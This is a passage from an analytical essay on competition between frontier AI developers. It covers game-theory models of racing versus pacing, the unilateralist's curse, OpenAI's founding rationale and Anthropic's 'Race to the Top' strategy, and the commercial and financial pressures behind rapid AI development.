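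If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, a safety rule would leave developers worse off, because they gain more from speed than they lose in setbacks. Between the thresholds, recklessness spreads even though everyone would be better off without it, so a rule would help. Above 78%, caution spreads without a rule. The paid race experiment used the same speed advantage and tested one risk level in each range. Contrary to the model's prediction, its players did not turn cautious at the highest level.

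The lowest range should not reassure anyone outside the race, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their thresholds also hold when developers share the damage from each other's setbacks, but the welfare measure excludes everyone else's losses.

### Outrunning the safety work

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model only the choice of speed, not precautions. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the leading firm's capability. Once capability exceeds that level, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits for good.

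The hazard depends on how far the leader is above the line, so pausing doesn't remove the danger at once. A system that is already too capable remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, profits grow at α − β for each unit of capability. Firms discount future profit at rate r. Pacing means that both firms move at speed g, exactly along the safety line. This carries no risk, and for each firm it is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If the hazard above the line is a constant h, racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times that profit.

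If r = 0.06, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, with time in years, pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 years of current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.02 + h). When the hazard h is 1% a year, racing is worth 33, so both firms prefer it, even though that hazard gives a 63% chance of disaster within a century. At 2% the two are worth the same, and at 3% racing is worth only 20, so both firms prefer pacing.

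Whether they do pace depends on α itself, not only on α − β. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the cutoffs are 2% and 5% a year.

- **Hazard below 2%: only racing lasts.** A firm that always races can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, because its rival can at most keep level. No arrangement to pace forever can survive if it pays less than that.
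- **Hazard between 2% and 5%: firms may race or pace.** Pacing can last because neither firm gains by breaking away. Racing can last too, because a firm that slows against a rival who never does will lose its lead and get only a short period of safety in return.
- **Hazard above 5%: pacing lasts and permanent racing does not.** A firm that is slightly ahead now gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the period without risk is worth more than the lead it gives up.

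The middle range works much like a stag hunt. At a hazard of 3%, two firms can stay in a race worth 20 to each even though a stable arrangement worth 25 is available, because neither can reach it by slowing down alone.

The cutoffs follow from how much a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that slows from racing to speed g gives up 1 − g units of capability a year. If its rival slows too, the firm loses only α − β per unit, because it also benefits from the rival's lower capability. If it slows alone, it loses the full α per unit. The gap between the cutoffs is therefore (1 − g)β, which is large when firms profit mainly at each other's expense. If α were 0.50 and β 0.46, pacing would still be worth 25, but a race could last at any hazard up to 25% a year, and at that hazard the race is worth less than 4.

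Pacing is also harder if the firms begin too far above the safety line. In the example with a 3% hazard, two level firms will pause if safety research can catch up in less than about five years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and the danger would continue in the meantime. This is a reason to agree on pacing early. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms can then advance faster while staying safe. With α back at 0.10, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.8% and 2%, and a permanent race at a 3% hazard is no longer an equilibrium.

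### What secrecy does to pacing

In the model so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. But AI companies usually have more capable systems than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. The delay lets a firm race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead it can keep.

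The longest delay at which pacing can still hold varies widely. With α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and a 3% hazard, the limit is about nine years, which no company would reach. If the hazard is instead 2.1%, where pacing is barely better than racing, the limit is ten months. With a 3% hazard but α = 0.50 and β = 0.46, it is about one year. Hidden progress therefore matters most when restraint brings little benefit or when rivals gain mainly by taking business from each other. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator follow their research.

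Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that openness can also backfire. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm would prefer to stop only after seeing its rival stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may never stop, which makes disaster certain. But when firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for confirmation instead of stopping first. An early stop becomes stable again only when news travels fast enough.

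Both papers assume that firms know how the danger grows with capability. Real developers don't know this, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the uncertainty would make pacing harder. The papers also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

### Three labs and a common rule

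Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of a race's speed comes from the wish to win and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger. He models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

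A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize over a rival by 2.5. But waiting has a benefit too, because safety knowledge builds up over time. One year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. He also removes each cause of the race in turn. In one case, a lottery decides who wins the prize, so a lab's speed no longer affects its chance of winning. In the other, each lab counts all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it.

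| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

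To explain the gap, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which equals the loss from waiting. In the race, it is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are the same loss from waiting, another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

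The contest's share of the problem depends on whether it is removed before or after the labs start counting all the danger they add. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the labs already count all the danger they add, the chance is down to 33% before the contest is removed, and removing it then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger treats every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, as if it were three times as large.

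Gan's average over the two orders attributes a 65% share to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%. The paper therefore does not prove that liability for damage would achieve little. In one of the two orders, making labs count the danger they add accounts for more than half of the total effect.

The figures of 18 and 69 months describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgements in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other causes can't explain. No strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the danger at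 full speed is below about 12%. The median risk in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites is 5% to 10%, although he argues that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the general case those surveys cover.

The common rule is also much stricter than the word "pacing" suggests, since a research share of 0.06% is close to a moratorium on capability research. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the labs mostly wait while it grows nearly 3,000-fold. The version that allows at most 12 months of delay is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

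### One careful lab, audits and open research

If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. Even this smaller reduction depends on the prize being large. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a rival may respond to modest restraint by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to 0.06% would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it.

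Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by moving faster. This follows almost directly from his setup, in which labs choose only their research share and the accord does not restrict that choice.

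His result on audits is more informative. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4%. Still, the fall to 54% is slightly larger than what one lab achieves by almost giving up capability research, so audits that really changed what labs spend would be worth having.

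The model's most surprising result is that open research would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. If every lab published every capability finding immediately, all three would be working from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh earlier arrival against greater danger as the whole industry would.

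Labs would be much less open than this in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that holds some research back has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this part of the model, could also use the published findings. The argument still explains why publishing safety reports alone would not have the same effect, since those reports would leave each lab's technical lead intact.

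### More competitors

Gan finds that competition gets worse quickly as more labs join. Two racing labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four labs would spend 95%, the most they can spend while leaving 5% for safety, with an 81% chance. In the main version of his model, the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes only from incentives. In another version, every extra lab adds its own danger. Each lab may then do less capability research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

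Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the same account, rivals should slow down too if one firm credibly commits to restraint, which is a more hopeful view than Gan's.

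These results favour fewer competitors, but they don't show that a monopoly would be safe. None of the models gives much weight to what customers or the public lose when one firm controls the technology.

### Where the models differ

In all of these models, firms can race faster than is good for them. In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, slowing down is valuable only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If the labs in Gan's scenario learned nothing from safety research, even the common rule would not slow them, because a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure.

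The models disagree about information less than they seem to, because they make different things public. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speeding up and respond, which deters cheating. In Gan's model, labs share the research itself, so none has a lead left to protect. A company that announces how far ahead it is, without letting anyone check its pace or use its findings, influences how hard companies compete but does not deter cheating or remove the need to protect a lead.

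The models also treat safety work differently, which matters when deciding whether to fund more of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms can advance more quickly without crossing the line. In Gan's, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which in most of his cases cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain. Both models hold safety effort fixed, so a racing firm cannot move people or computing power from safety to speed. Teams do this in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where safety falls because they choose to cut it.

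## Why people who fear a technology still build it

In the race models, developers hurry or cut corners because each wants to win. But someone can build a harmful technology without wanting to win. People who all want what is best for the world still disagree about what that is, and one of them acting alone can build a technology that the others fear.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many parties can act alone, the one with the most favourable estimate decides, so harmful acts happen too often. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two. He could have done so even if every other landowner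 had thought it a bad idea. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose a project is harmful, and N groups each study it independently. Each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it is good and going ahead. All of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, that chance is 5% for one group, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. This is true even if nobody is selfish or biased and the groups' average judgement is excellent, because any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement.

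The unilateralist's curse is strongest when the harm is hard to see. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each group's estimate of a project's value contains a random error. If the harm is only as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each group has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one, and with four groups the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance is less than 1% even with five groups. People who agree that a project is disastrous can therefore mostly trust each other to leave it alone, but there is no such agreement about AI.

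These figures are correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read many of the same papers and hire from the same pool, so their mistakes probably overlap. If twenty groups always shared a single judgement, the chance of a mistaken start would be 5%, the same as for one group. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 35%.

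When groups' judgements overlap, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but agreement between the groups is also less reassuring. Suppose each of five groups has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. A majority will approve it about 0.1% of the time if they judge independently, but 5% of the time if they all share one judgement. Shared enthusiasm is worse because it makes every group more likely to err. If it raises each group's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one of five otherwise independent groups goes ahead rises from 23% to 67%. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats optimism as a separate problem, because it can mislead even a group that has no rivals.

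### Remedies, and the opposite mistake

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way to do this is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing fails when the information is itself dangerous, as with the recipe for a virus, and well-informed people can still disagree.

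A group can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others have decided against the project, since otherwise the project will happen anyway. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as harmful, and each of five groups judges correctly 75% of the time. A group that sees only its favourable judgement should think the project 75% likely to be good. If it assumes the other four have judged against the project, the figure drops to 1 in 28, or under 4%.

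If all five groups reason this way, none will act, and no one can infer what they think from their inaction. It would work better for every group to set a higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that bar for a case where the true values of projects vary as much as the errors in the groups' estimates. A group on its own should go ahead if its estimate is positive. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one full standard deviation.

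The remaining approach is for people to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Groups can defer to existing laws and customs, or take a majority vote of everyone able to act. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If a project is good, and each of twenty parties has a 5% chance of misjudging it as bad, at least one will veto it 64% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has such a veto over the Council's resolutions. An agreement to slow AI is exposed to both problems, because the most optimistic developer can refuse to join, spoil the agreement for everyone, and then build the technology.

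Conformity would also have prevented some good things. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle may not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The essay accepts more caution about sharing weapons technology, but says people already understand those harms well.

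The examples are persuasive about dissent in general, though people probably remember the lone rebels who were right better than those who were wrong. The examples are less useful for judging mistakes that nobody can undo. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks the danger depends on what happens after someone acts. A chemist can propose a promising malaria drug despite signs of side effects, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong worries most about small chances of enormous disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

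### Who stays to build

A vote among those able to build a technology may leave out some of the people most worried about it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. Others leave partway through, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. The people who remain are less worried than the field as a whole.

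Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and everyone above 10% quits or refuses to work on the technology. The average estimate is 10% among all researchers but 5% among the builders, although nobody has changed their mind. An accident may even lower the average worry among builders if it persuades the most worried to resign.

Some builders seem to have been less worried from the start. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is now a frontier developer, called the idea that AI is a huge danger "farfetched" and said AI was much less likely to cause disaster than disease or violence. But many people keep working in the field despite their worries. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. These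 figures cover the whole field, so they don't measure how far the staff of frontier companies differ from people who left or turned down jobs there. Whatever worries they had at the time, the Anthropic researchers who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone had still chosen to join the company.

People who leave an AI lab can also increase the number of builders by starting another. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Grace noted in 2022 that many people concerned with AI safety had gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some were running the companies. Fear seems to drive some people away from frontier AI work and draw in others, who usually have to believe that their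 own participation makes things better.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI began later that year. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public by the founders' later lawsuit and by OpenAI.

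Altman's reasoning is a version of the replaceability argument, which holds that a person does little harm by building something that others would have built in any case. As a reason for founding a careful AI company, it has four premises:

1. The technology will come whether or not we build it.
2. Our joining will hardly speed it up.
3. We would build it more safely than the people who would otherwise get there first.
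4. If we gain a lead, we will spend it on safety.

Even if Altman is right that nobody can stop AI forever, it could arrive much later without OpenAI. The company's founders didn't treat the date as fixed. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk that they couldn't yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". By July 2017 he thought that enough hardware would lead researchers to the right algorithms. If progress depends on talented people and fast computers, a company that gathers both can bring the date forward. The belief that AI will come anyway also helps to make itself true, because each founder who acts on it gives the next one another rival to point to. Whether any technology is unstoppable is a separate historical question.

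OpenAI's early plans are hard to reconcile with the premise that joining a race makes little difference to its speed. Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In a July 2017 plan that OpenAI later published, Sutskever proposed to achieve the best AI results each year, expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.

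Some of this only moved researchers from one employer to another, and Google would have kept investing without any new rival. Nobody can measure how much OpenAI sped up AI development. But OpenAI did not replace the competitor it feared. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that by July 2023, Altman and Musk agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence. In most of the race models, each additional competitor makes the race more dangerous.

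### Would the new builder be safer?

Altman wrote in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That November he planned to have OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the company released any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued in *The OpenAI Mission* that it was important to deal with the risks of AGI before anyone created it, because a powerful system is hard to change once it is in use. These are serious intentions, and the first two come from private emails, so they are better evidence of motive than a press release would be.

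The founders' idea of safety was open to dispute, though. Musk feared DeepMind largely because he thought it would concentrate power, and he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI responded by trying to spread AI widely, at first by giving away its research. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the published version withholds, warned Musk that this openness might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. A company can sincerely aim to be the safe one and still choose a policy that other people worried about AI consider reckless.

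Even if a new company is safer than its rivals, it lowers the total risk only if its safety advantage outweighs the danger created by the extra competition. Suppose the existing developers would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe without the new company. The new company would have a 15% chance of causing one if it finished first, and it has a one in three chance of doing so. If its arrival didn't affect the other developers' safety or its own, the total risk would fall from 30% to 25%. But if the added competition makes every developer's system k percentage points more dangerous, the total risk is 25 + k percent, so joining helps only if k is below 5. In general, the company's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage must be greater than the risk its arrival adds.

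It matters a great deal whether the founders judge their own safety correctly. If their true risk is 25% rather than 15%, their arrival does harm once it adds more than 1.7 percentage points of risk. Rival founders can't all be the most careful. The unilateralist's curse applies again, because the people most likely to start a company are those with the highest estimates of how much safer they would be.

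*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the premise. It argues that AI carries several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) removes only one of them. People could still misuse well-aligned AI, even long after the first developer has finished. If there are four independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34%, and a perfect solution to alignment lowers it only to 27%. The argument is weaker against a company that also works on preventing misuse, but that company cannot control how people use its rivals' systems.

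### Would the lead go to safety?

OpenAI's founders thought carefully about how to get ahead. Sutskever's 2017 plan listed four things OpenAI needed to build safe AGI: the best results, more processors, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The list included no safety measures and no point at which the company would slow down. The focus on resources is natural in a progress report to a major backer, and Sutskever did say the purpose was to have a chance to set the conditions in which AGI would begin. But a lead improves safety only if the company is willing to give some of it up, and a company that has spent years and billions getting ahead will find that difficult.

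Anthropic offers better evidence for this premise. Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and the six-week delay to its next model is a recent example. Mowshowitz's verdict is more mixed. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't easily rely on that promise without knowing what evidence would convince the company.

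### The Race to the Top

Amodei's account of why he founded Anthropic focuses less than Altman's email on who would arrive first, and more on how a careful company could change the behaviour of all the others. The account dates from November 2026, more than five years after the founding and after great commercial success, so it is weaker evidence of his original motive than a message from the time would be. But it sets Anthropic the demanding standard of making the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

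Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", and insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and its risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry better. It also competes for staff by behaving responsibly. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

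If this works, it changes the calculation in the example. A company does good, even if it never finishes first, if it improves its rivals' safety more than its competition reduces it. It could pass the test even if its own systems were no safer than anyone else's.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the Race to the Top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but believes its record supports the strategy overall.

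Mowshowitz objects that by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view the world gets faster AI development in exchange for standards that are still too low. He also points out that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, but less powerfully. They disagree about how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much the whole field would slow if it did, and neither gives a figure for either effect.

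The recruiting story is a plausible account of how good practices spread, but it comes from the company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give rival companies a false idea of its importance. The pressure should work best for practices that are easy to see and that rivals can copy without losing much ground, such as publishing a risk report. A rival that copied a slower pace would lose far more, and Amodei now asks for a law to limit speed, which suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

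### Builders who expect more good than harm

Many people who build AI don't need to justify it by arguing that others would build it anyway, because they think it will do far more good than harm. Zuckerberg dismissed the danger in 2016 while praising a system that he claimed could diagnose skin cancer as accurately as the best dermatologist. Amodei takes the danger far more seriously, but he too came to AI for its benefits. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

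Someone who fears AI can still have a strong reason to build it quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of everyone alive. For someone who counts only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. So a builder who puts that chance at 10%, but expects safety researchers to learn almost nothing in an extra year, has a reason to keep going, while one who puts it at 2%, and thinks a year of work could halve it, should want to wait. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

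Less noble motives can produce the same choice. Grace mentions the fascination of figuring out how minds work, and the discomfort that people who love technology feel when they oppose it. These motives don't require bad faith or make an estimate of the benefits wrong, but they give builders a reason to accept a favourable estimate too easily.

A favourable estimate also doesn't settle who should be allowed to act on it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties who are able to carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest it might be morally better to give everyone affected a vote. An optimistic AI builder could accept such a vote and still expect to win it, because the voters would include everyone waiting for a medical cure.

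## Commercial incentives: who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Founders who expect AI to do more good than harm still have to raise most of the money to build it from investors. Those investors profit if the company moves quickly, but most of the people an accident could hurt own no part of the company, and it may be unable to pay for the damage.

### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth when it listed in November 2026. It plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $500 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Other people bear at least 97% of the expected harm.

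This affects how much the company will spend on safety. If three more months of testing would halve the risk, the testing would be worth $250 billion to society but at most $7.5 billion to the company. If the delay would also cost the company $20 billion in sales, its owners would do better to skip the testing.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that people who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what a court orders, have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up risky activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it partly covers damage they would not have paid for anyway.

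The problem is worse for smaller companies. A start-up worth $1 billion would bear 0.002% of a $50 trillion loss, and a company about to go bankrupt would bear almost none of it. A successful developer therefore has more to lose from a disaster than one that is falling behind.

Some shareholders have wider interests than the company they own. An index fund holds shares in every large company, so $50 trillion in damage would also reduce the value of its other holdings. By the end of 2026, such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to an estimate in *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They have a financial reason to want more caution than the company would choose, but few votes to press for it.

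Human extinction is a special case because nobody would be left to sue or collect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility. The founders would die too, which should matter to them far more than $15 billion, but that gives them a reason to slow down only if they think their restraint would make extinction less likely.

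### Why developers have to keep training

Training a leading AI model costs more than a young company earns, so the company has to raise money. Investors provide it because they expect revenue, and customers pay mainly for models that are among the best available. Because rivals release better ones every few months, the company then has to train another model, usually a more expensive one, and raise money again.

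*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic described part of this cycle in its draft prospectus, the document that introduces a company to investors before it sells shares. Anthropic said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

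Customers can also leave quickly. In the first half of 2026, 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026). In 2025, nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers, neither with a long-term contract, according to the same newspaper's *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

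When Anthropic lost ground in the summer of 2026, its growth slowed but its business did not shrink, which gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer falls behind. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Mowshowitz partly blames weaker models, because people disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Demand may also dip in summer. Even so, third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

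These are the main figures for Anthropic, some of which come from the company and some only from the press:

| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Press report on the draft prospectus (Los Angeles Times) |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $7.33 billion | Press report on the draft prospectus (Los Angeles Times) |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company statement in the public prospectus (Los Angeles Times) |
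| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company statement, unaudited (*Anthropic Aktie Prognose*) |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Company statement in the public prospectus (Mowshowitz) |
| Agreed future spending on computing | Over $650 billion in disclosed deals, perhaps $1 trillion in all | Press count and outside estimates (The Irish Times) |
| Market value, 30 November 2026 | About $1.42 trillion | Press report (*Anthropic Aktie Prognose*) |

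Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because notes it had sold to investors became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic had plenty of money in June and raised another $93.5 billion from its listing, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), so it could easily afford to wait a few weeks.

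The longer-term pressure on Anthropic comes from its contracts. It expected to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company and one of its rivals, about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. It must also pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing. The disclosed deals total nearly ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can pay for them comfortably only if it keeps growing.

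Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei is asking Congress to slow that process for every frontier developer. The two positions are consistent, but they leave Anthropic little room to slow down alone.

Other companies have committed themselves to rapid growth. The ratings agency Moody's put the future commitments of the five largest data-centre operators at $2.8 trillion, according to The Irish Times. These operators need AI developers to keep buying computing power, so a slowdown would hurt them too.

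### Company structures meant to resist the pressure

OpenAI's founders tried to keep commercial pressure out of its most important decisions. They started it as a nonprofit. When OpenAI created a business in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns and left control with the nonprofit's board, which had no legal duty to increase profits.

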